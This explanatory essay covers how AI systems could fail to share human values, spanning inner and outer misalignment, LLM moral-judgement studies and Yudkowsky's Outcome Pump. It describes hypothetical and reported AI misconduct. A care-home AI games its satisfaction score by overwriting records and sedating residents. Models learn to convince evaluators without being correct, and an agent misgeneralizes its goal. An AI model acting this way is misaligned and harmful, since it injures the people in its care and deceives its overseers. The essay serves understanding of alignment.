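# Three ways an AI could fail to share human values: not understanding them, understanding them partly, or knowing them and not acting on them

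## What are the three ways an AI could fail to share human values?

*Misalignment Risks*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, uses researcher Paul Christiano's definition of AI alignment as the problem of building machines that "faithfully try to do what we want them to do". A machine can fail to do this in several ways, and the debate about human values and AI is largely about which of them to worry about.

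In *incomprehension*, the AI has no usable model of what people want. This is the "straw Vulcan" picture, named after the science-fiction logician who can't make sense of human feeling. In *partial understanding*, the account of human values that guides the AI omits something important or gives it the wrong weight. People who fear this failure usually also think that value is fragile, meaning that a future built on an almost correct account could still be nearly worthless. In *knowledge without motivation*, the AI can say or predict what people want, but this knowledge doesn't determine what it does.

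To tell these failures apart, one has to ask separate questions about the same system. What can it represent? A program that can forecast which patients will complain about a new meal plan represents some of their wants, whatever it then does with the forecast. What does its goal contain, that is, which outcomes count as better and which as worse? And what drives its choices? An AI may have an instruction in front of it, and repeat that instruction when somebody asks, while its actions follow a habit that training happened to reward. (With trained systems it is often unclear what "goal" refers to. CeSIA reads it off behaviour: a system is goal-directed if it keeps bringing about the same sort of outcome, even in situations that are new to it.)

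In this debate, *understanding* means representing what people want well enough to predict or judge it. *Caring* means that what people want governs the AI's choices, whether or not it has feelings.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish between a system knowing an objective and having it as its own. They consider a trained system that itself searches through possible plans, and describe two ways the training objective could end up inside it. The system can internalise the training objective, meaning that its own objective shifts until the two match. Or it can merely model the training objective as part of its knowledge of the world, while its own objective may be something else. They illustrate this with humans, whom evolution selected for spreading their genes. We now know this, but few people care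 how common their genes become. The paper offers this only as an analogy, and leaves open how many trained networks have an objective of their own.

### Where a system's knowledge and goals come from

Much writing on the subject assumes an agent with a *utility function*, a rule that gives every outcome a number. One part of the agent predicts what each plan would lead to, the utility function scores the predicted outcomes, and the agent takes the plan with the highest score. Because the agent's knowledge is separate from its goal, learning to predict better does not change the utility function.

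Developers train a language model instead of writing a utility function into it. They begin with *pretraining*, in which they feed enormous amounts of text to a neural network (a very large collection of adjustable numbers), and a training procedure changes the numbers so that the network predicts the text better. This stage reduces a penalty, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, identify as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual text. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave the correct next word a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if the probability was one in a hundred. The formula doesn't include human welfare, but people wrote the text, and predicting what people write takes a good deal of information about what they want. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* says that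 such models need concepts like helpfulness and honesty at a very early stage, but that a system can have these concepts without being motivated by them.

*Post-training* then pushes the model towards chosen behaviour. Developers show it examples of good answers, or let it produce answers and reinforce those that score well. In one widespread method, people rank several of the model's answers. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) says these rankings give the AI a partial encoding of human values. "Partial" seems right, since the rankings cover only the answers the model produced and the qualities a rater could see.

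The score in post-training is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that the proxy includes the choice of training data as well as the scoring rule. They give the example of a self-driving car that learns by imitating human drivers. Hazards are rare in the data, so a model can improve its average score by predicting more exactly how people drift on a wide, empty road, even as it gets worse at avoiding collisions.

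The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made language models better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often.

### One care home, three failures

Suppose a care home operator tells an AI to raise residents' satisfaction. The AI receives a weekly satisfaction score, which drops when staff record complaints or signs of distress. The AI can edit records, draw up staff rotas and adjust medication.

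The first way is not understanding human values at all. The system treats satisfaction as a field in a database and writes the highest permitted value into every row. It has no information about residents as people who might be bored or in pain, so the number represents nothing to it, and it has not outwitted anybody by changing it. Such a system would also fail at ordinary predictions, and could not foresee that a family will phone the next morning, or why.

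A system with partial understanding has learned from the records that residents like to be warm, free of pain and undisturbed at night. It has not learned that they also like to decide when to get up, to argue with the cook and to refuse a pill. It sedates people because sedation scores well on every preference it has learned.

In the third case, the AI knows the residents thoroughly but isn't motivated to act on that knowledge. When asked about sedation, it correctly explains that nobody in the building wants it, that the families would be horrified, and that the operator never meant the instruction this way. It then sedates the residents anyway, because drowsy people complain less and the score rises.

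In both of the last two cases, an inspector walking through the ward would see people asleep in chairs at noon. Behaviour alone often cannot show which failure has occurred, and test designers have run into this problem. *ConflictBench* (2026), a set of interactive scenarios in which human interests can conflict with an AI's own, includes a rubric for runs in which the AI failed to save a person. The failure counts as one of capability if the AI was "too limited or confused" to help, and as one of alignment if it was competent and self-interested. The judge is told to check the AI's written reasoning for signs such as a sound rescue plan followed by unrelated actions. This check is sensible, but it works only to the extent that the written reasoning reflects what produced the action.

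### Two versions of partial understanding

The sedating system with partial understanding lacked a piece of knowledge. But people also say an AI "only partly grasps" human values when it knows all of them but its goal leaves some out. The two cases are easy to confuse because the same calculation can lead to the same decision in both.

In this example, each plan gets a score from 0 to 10 for comfort and another for autonomy, and the sum of the two measures what residents want. Sedation gets 9 for comfort and 0 for autonomy, for a total of 9. Hiring more night staff and letting people choose their own bedtimes gets 7 and 8, for a total of 15, so residents would prefer it.

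- With an incomplete model, the AI aims at whatever the residents want, but it believes that they want only comfort. It compares 9 with 7 and sedates.
- With an incomplete goal, the AI predicts all four numbers correctly, but its utility function counts only comfort. It compares 9 with 7 and sedates.

The two systems respond differently to new information about what people want. If the residents wrote to each system to explain that they would rather be chilly and awake than warm and half asleep, the system with the incomplete model would revise its estimate and stop, while the system with the incomplete goal would carry on because it had already predicted everything in the letter.

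The correction works in the one case because the goal refers to whatever the residents want. Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which a system's objective comes to "point to" the information in its model, so the objective improves as the model does. If the developers had instead copied an early guess about the residents into a fixed list, any gaps in that guess could become gaps in the goal, and teaching the system more would improve its knowledge without changing the list.

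An incomplete goal combined with a complete model is very close to knowledge without motivation. For autonomy, the two are the same, because the AI knows that residents want to run their own lives but this has no effect on what it does. We could also remove warmth from the goal, then relief from pain, until only the weekly score remained. The failure would not change in kind at any step, but fewer of the things residents want would affect the AI's choices. It is natural to call the failure "partial understanding" while the goal still includes most of what humans value, and "knowledge without motivation" when it includes little or none of it, but I wouldn't expect two careful people to draw the boundary in the same place.

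*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an example that falls between partial understanding and knowing without acting: an AI that has almost every human value but lacks the taste for novelty. If that AI were a superintelligence, meaning it far exceeded the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, it would almost certainly know that people get bored. An AI's ability to answer questions about human values therefore suggests that it understands them, but doesn't show that its goals include them all.

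### Outer and inner misalignment

Alignment researchers more often divide the subject into outer and inner alignment. Hubinger and colleagues define the *outer* alignment problem as the gap between what the programmers intend and the objective they train the system on. The *inner* alignment problem is the gap between that training objective and the one the trained system ends up pursuing.

Their toy example of the inner problem is an agent that learns to walk through mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, and only a maze with blue doors would show which goal the agent had learned. Something similar happened in a real experiment that both CeSIA and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describe. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the same end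 of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, even though the reward had been correct throughout.

The division into outer and inner misalignment concerns how a system came to be wrong, whereas the three failures concern what is wrong with the finished system, so the two do not match up. If the care home's score rewarded sedation during training, the misalignment is outer. If nurses instead checked on every resident in person and rewarded only real contentment, but quiet wards had always been contented wards and the system learned to aim for quiet, the misalignment is inner. That system may still sedate people once it has access to the medicine cupboard. Either history can produce an incomplete goal or knowledge without motivation. A single outer error can also produce different failures. If systems are rewarded for the number in the database, a crude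 one will overwrite the number because it has no idea of contentment, while a sophisticated one will overwrite it knowing that nobody is happier. An AI that sincerely aims at what residents want, but has a fact about them wrong, need not be misaligned in either sense, because on Christiano's definition it is still faithfully trying.

The outer–inner division also has problems. *Outer vs inner misalignment* proposes sorting failures by their *primary* cause, either bad training rewards or the way the system generalises from them, which implies that many cases will have both. Alex Turner objects to using the division as a plan of work. As CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023) summarises his essay, the plan is to capture what we want in a loss function (the formula that training drives down), train the AI on it, and get the AI to care about nothing else. Turner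 holds that each step adds a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. If he is right, a system could learn to care about people without anyone first writing a perfect objective.

### Whose values?

"Human values" can mean at least three things. The narrowest is the intention of the person giving the instruction. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes an old computer with a "Do What I Mean" (DWIM) command, which tried to work out what the user had meant by a mistyped line. CeSIA notes that researchers most often mean intention when they discuss alignment. For example, a request for coffee means coffee the way you like it. A wider sense is ordinary moral judgement, by which almost anybody would condemn drugging healthy people to improve a score. The widest is what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

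The care-home example and most of the arguments about the three failures need only ordinary moral judgement. But an AI can satisfy one sense of "human values" and fail another. An operator might privately want silent wards and a small wage bill, and an AI might read that intention correctly and act on it. Measured by his intention, the AI has not failed, even though the residents are still asleep at noon.

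## How much of what people want can AI systems understand?

The care-home AI that overwrites a satisfaction score, without understanding that residents can be bored or in pain, resembles many fictional characters. The most famous is Mr Spock of *Star Trek*, whose father's people, the Vulcans, live by logic and suppress their emotions. TV Tropes, a website that catalogues storytelling conventions, calls such a character a *straw Vulcan*. The story presents him as the rational one, but his reasoning keeps failing and a more compassionate character solves the problem. *Communicating rationality to the public* contains the transcript of a 2011 talk about straw Vulcans by Julia Galef, who writes about reasoning.

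Galef plays a scene in which Spock's shuttle has crashed on a hostile planet. Spock shows the inhabitants his superior weapons, expecting them to run away, but they get angry and attack, which he calls illogical. The ship's doctor, McCoy, answers that the inhabitants were perfectly predictable "to anyone with feeling". Galef disagrees with both men. A rational person with Spock's repeated experience of emotional people would have expected the anger, so Spock was irrational to ignore that evidence.

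Galef was talking about human reasoning, but her disagreement with McCoy also applies to AI. If predicting people requires feelings, as McCoy thinks, a machine without them will keep misjudging us. On Galef's view, prediction instead requires evidence about people and a way to learn from it.

A straw Vulcan AI would calculate superbly but fail to understand love, jokes, or unstated wishes. (The AI researcher Richard Loosemore has argued that such a mind could not do much damage.) People who expect AI to turn out this way have quite different reasons.

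*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) reports that many ethics and philosophy scholars think moral judgement requires experiences such as joy and suffering. Speaking to Knowledge at Wharton, Terwiesch put their doubt about AI as a question: "How can a computer that has never been alive relate to the human struggle?"

Others hold that understanding values requires a body. Theories of embodied cognition trace our concepts to sensing and moving. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) distinguish a strong version of these theories, in which nobody can understand social life without taking part in it, from a moderate one, in which descriptions written by participants can be enough.

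The oldest claim in AI on this question is that no amount of data can supply common sense, the background knowledge people bring to every situation and mostly never think to state.

### The common-sense problem

For decades the evidence favoured the sceptics. Programmers tried to write common sense down. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started the largest attempt, Cyc, in 1984. Its staff typed in facts too obvious to tell an adult, such as that you have to be awake to eat. After many years and millions of entries, the system still fell well short of a small child's common sense.

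You can see why if you try to write such an entry about what people want. People want to be warm, but not in a heatwave. Even in a heatwave, some want a hot bath, though probably not if they feel faint. Each exception needs a rule for when it applies, and that rule has exceptions too.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that more effort would not fix this. If people needed a rule to tell them when to apply a rule, they would need another rule for that one, and so on, and they would never act. He thought people avoid this regress through skill. Because they have bodies and needs and are always in the middle of doing something, the relevant features of a situation simply strike them as relevant, whereas a list of facts provides no such starting point.

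In the late 1980s Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, extended the argument to neural networks, which learn from examples rather than from rules that someone writes. Any finite set of examples fits many patterns, and which one seems natural depends on the learner. They thought a network would generalise the way people do only if it shared human needs and emotions and had something like a human body. This argument is better than McCoy's because it leads to a prediction that a trained system could get its examples right and then go wrong on new cases in ways that no person would.

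Early attempts to automate ethics also fit the sceptical view. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, a program that a professional medical ethicist trained with cases such as a patient refusing treatment. For each possible response, the ethicist entered numbers for how strongly it engaged four duties (respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just) and marked the response she judged right. The program then searched for a procedure that would reproduce her verdicts. It needed one definite answer per case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. The ethicist also still had to turn each patient's situation into numbers, which is the hardest step and the one that takes common sense.

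### Why predicting text rewards modelling what people want

Pretraining trains a network to predict the next word in a text, and picking up what people want helps it do this. Suppose a man in a story tells his family not to bother about his birthday, but on the day he keeps looking out of the window. The next sentence begins "He felt", and the next word is "disappointed". The network is more likely to predict that word if it has picked up that the man wanted his family to mark the day, despite what he told them.

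A model that takes what the man says at face value will favor "relieved" and might give "disappointed" a probability of one in fifty, for a penalty of about 3.9. A model that has learned how people hide their wishes might give "disappointed" a probability of one half, for a penalty of about 0.7. Similar differences arise across an enormous number of complaints, love letters, jokes and court judgments, many of which make sense only if you know what somebody wanted. Training therefore rewards a model for correctly inferring unstated wishes, which the straw Vulcan is supposed to miss.

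This shows only that there is an incentive. A network might do well enough with simpler patterns, such as the tendency of "birthday" and "window" to come before sad words. Some evidence suggests that it learns more than that. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work on moral foundations, the categories of moral concern in the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory, such as care, fairness and loyalty. Researchers found that a simple linear rule could recover these categories from a model's internal activity, especially in its middle layers. The same review lists reasons for caution, including gaps between the abstract principles a model endorses and its verdicts on particular cases.

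Models also pick up moral habits that no developer would put in on purpose. In *Road Rage Against the Machine* (2026), Chu, Liu and colleagues report that language models share a human bias towards blaming driverless cars. The models most likely learned this bias from their training text, which contains people's prejudices as well as their principles.

### Predicting what people approve of

The first large tests of moral judgement in AI predate today's chatbots. The ETHICS dataset, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, paired short scenarios with labels such as right and wrong and tested whether models could reproduce the labels. Delphi (2021) learned from 1.75 million human moral judgements, most of them from educated crowd workers in the United States. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), small changes of context affected Delphi less than the models in the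 ETHICS study. Both projects trained models on moral labels, and the more interesting question today is what a general-purpose model knows without that training.

Strimling and colleagues studied how well language models understand everyday manners. They combined 37 behaviours (such as laughing, flirting, reading and belching) with 15 places (such as a bus, a church and a job interview) to get 555 scenarios. They had 555 American adults each rate 50 scenarios from 0, extremely inappropriate, to 9, extremely appropriate, which gave about 40 ratings per scenario. Then they asked language models to estimate the average rating people in the United States would give.

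GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, missed the average by 0.68 points per scenario and explained 89 per cent of the variation between scenarios. All 555 people were further from the average than the model was. When the researchers rounded the model's answers to whole numbers, as the people had to, it was still closer to the average than 553 of them. The researchers tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in August 2025, and with the same rounding, each was closer to the average than at least 96 per cent of the participants.

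The comparison somewhat favors the models, because the people gave their own opinion while the researchers told the models to guess the average. Someone who dislikes whistling may know the average rating and still give a different one. Strimling and colleagues reply that people judging what is appropriate are mostly reporting a shared standard, which seems fair for belching in church but less so for kissing at the movies. They agree that it would be better to give people and models the same task. Still, an average error of 0.68 on a ten-point scale is small regardless of how the people did, and a system could not have achieved it without a usable model of what people object to.

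The mistakes are more directly relevant to Dreyfus's prediction. The table gives the average human rating for some of the scenarios that GPT-4.5 got most wrong, and how far each model's estimate was above or below it.

| Scenario | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
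| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |

Strimling and colleagues offer explanations for some of the models' errors, which they call speculative. Three of the four models may have misjudged reading in church because they pictured someone with a novel, whereas people there read hymns and prayers. The models may have judged mumbling in a cinema too harshly because mumbling sounds rude, though it is the considerate way to talk there. They may have judged kissing in a cinema too leniently because it is common in films and novels, where nobody sits behind the couple trying to see the screen. Across all 555 scenarios, the models also tended to err in the same direction, with correlations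 between their errors of 0.29 to 0.60, which suggests a common cause, perhaps the text they all learned from. Dreyfus would have recognised these errors, but he would have had more trouble explaining why there are so few, or why the later models got waving to a friend nearly right.

Matthew Grizzard and colleagues got a less favorable result when they compared two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with average ratings from 940 people on 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that the models' predictions correlated highly with the human ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. A high correlation doesn't require the ratings to match. If people rate three acts at 3, 5 and 7 and a model predicts 1, 5 and 9, the correlation is perfect, but the model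 is off by two points on two of the three acts. Grizzard's team found that the models exaggerated in a similar way, rating good and neutral acts as better than people did and bad acts as worse.

The same exaggeration appears in work based on the Moral Machine, a website that asked people around the world whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) found that models broadly shared human preferences, such as saving more lives, but held them less flexibly. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compared the GPT-4o family with people on a scale where 0 means that a feature makes no difference to who is saved. The preference for sparing people who were obeying the law was 0.4 for humans and 0.8 for the models, and the preference for saving humans over pets was 0.6 for humans and 0.9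 for the models. But the models had a weaker preference based on age (0.2) than people did (0.5).

Strimling's and Grizzard's teams asked models to predict other people's ratings, while the Moral Machine studies asked models to make the choices themselves. A model that chooses differently from most people may still know what most people would choose, so the driverless-car results are weaker evidence of ignorance than they seem.

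### Advice and the reasons behind it

Agreement with an average doesn't show whether a model can explain itself to a person with a real problem. Meincke and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 answer 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. All the dilemmas had appeared after the model's release, so it couldn't have memorised Appiah's replies. They gave it one of his columns as a guide to style. They then showed the advice, without saying who had written it, to 100 people recruited online, 69 business students, and a panel of academics and clergy.

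Raters who scored one piece of advice at a time found the two sources about equally useful. When other raters saw both answers side by side, they preferred the model's 57 per cent of the time. Experts preferred it in 55.5 per cent of choices, but only 11 of them made this comparison and the difference could easily be chance. The study supports the claim that informed people couldn't see a difference in usefulness, which is far from the stereotype of a logical AI that doesn't understand people. The ratings date from autumn 2023, and the model is several generations old.

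The source of the advice also changed how people felt about it. In a later experiment with 642 people, participants chose an AI adviser 27.4 per cent of the time before reading any advice. This rose to 46.8 per cent after they had read both answers and been told who wrote each one. Among people who read the answers without being told who wrote them, the figure was 53.7 per cent. The researchers concede that the initial rise may come partly from a change in the question, from whose advice people would want to whose advice was more useful.

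Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, got a similar result with a later model. Their American raters judged GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that the study used 900 raters and 50 dilemmas, and that the two sources did not differ on nuance. Meincke and colleagues note a weakness in the comparison, which is that some of Appiah's columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

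A deeper worry about all such ratings is that readers may be rewarding good prose. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that investigations of this kind should be treated with skepticism. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans compare GPT-4's moral evaluations with human ones. A reply titled *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* attributed GPT-4's high ratings to its style. Meincke's team reduced the problem by having GPT-4 imitate Appiah, but they admit they can't separate the substance of the advice from its delivery.

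MoReBench, a benchmark from 2025, tests models' moral reasoning using dilemmas and criteria that philosophers wrote for a good analysis of each one. An automated judge checks which criteria a model's answer meets. Strong models score only about 60 to 75 per cent. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, suspected that the test was at fault, since nobody writing an essay mentions every relevant consideration. They instead asked models to write the list of criteria for each dilemma, as the philosophers had done. On 100 dilemmas, the lists from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered between 83.6 and 89.0 per cent of the philosophers' criteria.

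Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's instructions by being too tied to one line of argument. After they had a model rewrite those criteria, the average score for the original answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Some of these results are less impressive than they sound. Language models rewrote the criteria to be more general, which made them easier to meet, and language models also wrote and judged the answers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, covered 86.2 per cent of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The test doesn't show whether this is because moral considerations are easy to list or because the judging was lenient.

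The points that only one side raised are more informative. Models gave far more general advice on framing and practical wisdom (2,559 items to the philosophers' 542). Philosophers raised slightly more points about consequences, harms and benefits (917 to 878), and had a larger lead on effects on someone's career, finances or reputation (152 to 85). So the models identified the kinds of things that matter, but were a little worse at predicting what would happen to the particular person involved.

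### How stable the judgements are

A person who understands a dilemma should give the same advice however the question is phrased, but models often don't. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) is the best-known demonstration of this. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the paper's four studies. In the first study, 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on wrongdoing, and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. The models were more altruistic than the people. In the moral dilemmas, they also had a much stronger *omission bias*, a preference for doing nothing even when acting would help more people.

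A second study, with 474 new participants, varied the wording and found another bias, towards the word "no". A model might answer no when you ask whether you should report a colleague, then no again when you ask whether you should keep quiet, reversing its advice about the same situation. People's answers stayed comparatively steady when the wording changed. The preprint *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* reports that GPT-4o did not show the "no" bias. Both biases appeared again in tests that used everyday quarrels from a Reddit forum.

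The fourth study matters most for the straw Vulcan. Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 and found both biases in the version that developers had tuned for chat, but not in the version that had only been through pretraining. A version that other researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments didn't have them either. If this holds beyond one family of models, the biases come from post-training rather than from a failure to learn common sense from text. The likely reason is that raters reward cautious answers.

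Models' answers also shift with other changes that should be irrelevant. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's choice, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral preferences don't hold up. This is a bigger problem for the Moral Machine comparisons, which depend on forced choices between two options, than for studies that ask for a number or an explanation.

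Something like mood can also affect models' moral judgements. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven models on two datasets and found that adding positive emotion made them judge acts more acceptable, while negative emotion made them harsher. This reversed up to 20 per cent of yes-or-no verdicts, although more capable models were less susceptible. Such susceptibility is a defect in an adviser, but it is nearly the opposite of being insensitive to emotion. People's feelings also affect their judgement, and the models seem to have learned this from them.

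Some instability in a model's moral answers even depends on understanding what people value. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reviews evidence of "moral mimicry", in which a model fits its moral justifications to the political identity that a prompt suggests. You couldn't rely on such a model for a considered view of its own, but to write different justifications for a conservative and a liberal, it has to represent what each of them cares about. MedEthEx could not do this for two ethicists. Another finding in the review fits the sceptics better. On a test based on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, models reach the highest stage, but their results drop substantially when the language or the prompt changes. The review takes this as a sign that they are matching the form of good answers rather than reasoning from principles.

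### Whose judgements the models have learned

A model that learns values from text learns most about the people who write most of it. More than 93 per cent of the training data for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was in English. In 2021 Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues asked it to summarise texts from different cultures, and published the full analysis in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026). Its summaries described Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty and turned a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel into a case for controlling immigration. Its summaries of United Nations documents preserved more of their values, perhaps because committees from many countries had negotiated the wording.

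GPT-3 in that form no longer exists, and developers have since done a great deal of post-training, so we can't assume current models make the same errors. But the unevenness remains. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2025 study in which models' verdicts matched people's well in some languages and poorly in others. Strimling and colleagues tested only American norms and warn that the models might do worse at predicting manners in culturally distant societies.

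Greater capability may not close the gap. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) put questions based on Haidt's theory to models from most of the major developers. Their answers differed from one another and from those of a nationally representative human sample, and the differences grew as the models became more capable. As with the Moral Machine, Kirgis asked for the models' own judgements, not predictions of other people's. A model could get better at predicting what the average person thinks while its own judgements move further away, but the study didn't test this.

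### Which parts of the picture survive

An AI doesn't need feelings to predict people, contrary to McCoy's claim. GPT-4.5's predictions of what Americans consider appropriate were closer to the collective view than individual Americans' own judgments were, and explaining this doesn't require assuming that the model feels embarrassment. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* reports that models occasionally refused a request on the grounds that an AI has no personal feelings or moral preferences, but answered when the request was repeated in a standard form.

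Defenders of the feelings claim can still appeal to a stronger sense of understanding. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* distinguishes moral performance, which means producing appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which means producing them on the basis of the considerations that make them appropriate. The studies above mostly measure performance. Zhu and Lazar's study comes closest to examining models' reasons, but they say it doesn't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons. An AI needs only a usable model of what people want to count as understanding them. But competence matters a good deal when deciding whether to trust the AI, as do studies that compare what a model says with what it does.

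The strong claim about bodies has held up almost as poorly, because language models learned about manners from text. People with bodies wrote that text, so this evidence doesn't weaken the moderate claim. Reading that somebody whistled at a funeral is also different from being in the room. Zhu and Lazar cite EgoNormia, a 2025 test that shows models first-person video and asks which behaviour would be appropriate. The best models of the time that could process images did far worse than people. Newer models may well have narrowed the gap, but a high score on written scenarios doesn't show that a model can judge what is appropriate from what it sees, as a robot in a care home would need to do.

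Dreyfus was right that nobody would give machines common sense by writing rules. His extended argument, that a network without human needs and a human body would not generalise as we do, seems wrong for ordinary situations and remains undecided for others. Almost every test described here gives the model a short scenario in which somebody has already picked out the facts that matter. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticises this reliance on prepared cases. In real life, a nurse has to notice, among a hundred other things, that a usually talkative resident has gone quiet, and noticing it is most of the task. Zhu and Lazar, who are optimistic about models' moral reasoning, accept that a model could write excellent criteria and still fail when it has to find out for itself what matters.

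The tests also cover only familiar kinds of situations. The Ethicist's dilemmas were new to GPT-4, but advice columns have long answered questions about infidelity. Nobody has shown that a model can judge what people would want in circumstances unlike anything in its training data. It is hard to see how the same methods could show this, because each study needs a human answer to compare with the model's. If an AI could offer everyone a drug that permanently ended boredom, for example, people surveyed about it would also be guessing whether they would want it.

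## Why might an almost correct account of human values still lead to disaster?

GPT-4.5's small errors about everyday manners would do little harm in most uses. Long before such models existed, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that a similarly small error in a powerful system's goal could be ruinous. He thought that if the goal omitted even one part of what people value, they could lose nearly everything they value. Some steps in his argument have much better support than others.

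### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky asks you to imagine that your elderly mother is in a burning building. You use a wheelchair and can't go in to get her, but you have an Outcome Pump, a device containing a small time machine that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. If you set it to heads and toss a coin, you will see heads. The pump has no mind and doesn't understand English.

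You can also ask the pump for more of something, by making a reset less likely the more of it you get. Suppose you hold up your mother's photograph and tell the pump to make resets less likely the further she is from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, far from the centre. The pump has an emergency Regret Button, but it also makes any future in which you press that button extremely unlikely. A burning beam falls on you before you can reach the button, and that future scores well too because you didn't press it.

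The pump would produce an explosion rather than a firefighter if it favoured distance strongly enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without the pump there is a one-in-ten chance that somebody carries your mother 30 metres from the centre, and a one-in-a-million chance that an explosion throws her 300 metres. The rescue is 100,000 times more likely. If the pump is set gently, so that every extra 100 metres makes a future ten times more likely to escape a reset, the odds of the explosion relative to the rescue rise by a factor of about 500, but the rescue is still about 200 times more likely. If the tenfold increase comes with every extra 30 metres instead, the factor is a billion, and the explosion becomes 10,000 times more likely than the rescue. The wish is the same in both cases, but the second setting applies more *optimisation pressure*, which is how hard and how widely a system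 searches for outcomes that score highly.

If you add to the wish that the building must not explode, your mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck instead. In a 2012 retelling, *Value is Complex and Fragile*, you wish more carefully for her to be sitting comfortably in the chair next to you within ten minutes, with no physical or mental damage. All thirteen firefighters rush into the house at once. One brings her out, and the others die or suffer crippling injuries, because you forgot to mention anybody except your mother.

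Yudkowsky argues that such wishes look safe because people never consider plans they would find appalling. In his example, some early biologists expected that selection for small populations would produce animals that held back from breeding. When experimenters enforced that selection in the laboratory, they got cannibalism, especially of immature females. The biologists had thought only of solutions they would have used themselves.

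More patches don't help, because there are far too many possible outcomes to write a patch for each. You object to blowing up a building with your mother inside because you foresee that she would die and judge that outcome to be terrible, not because you have a rule against it. A patch records one verdict of this procedure without giving the pump the procedure itself. Yudkowsky compares this to teaching a machine arithmetic by typing in one sum after another, a list that a machine able to add wouldn't need.

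The procedure you use to judge outcomes is also large. You want your mother to live, but you also want her unburnt and preferably not terrified. You would give up the family dog to save her, though you'd rather not. You might hesitate to sacrifice a stranger, and it might matter whether the stranger had volunteered. Yudkowsky describes the procedure's size as its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that would reproduce a person's judgements. That length is finite because a brain is finite, but he thinks it is big, and that no single principle such as happiness can replace the procedure.

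Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". In a 2024 note, he says that this concerns what a superintelligence would have to want, not what it could understand. The conclusion depends on how powerful the pump is. A pump that could only summon a fire engine would need only a short wish, and Yudkowsky puts genies that aren't very powerful or intelligent in a separate category.

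### A future without boredom

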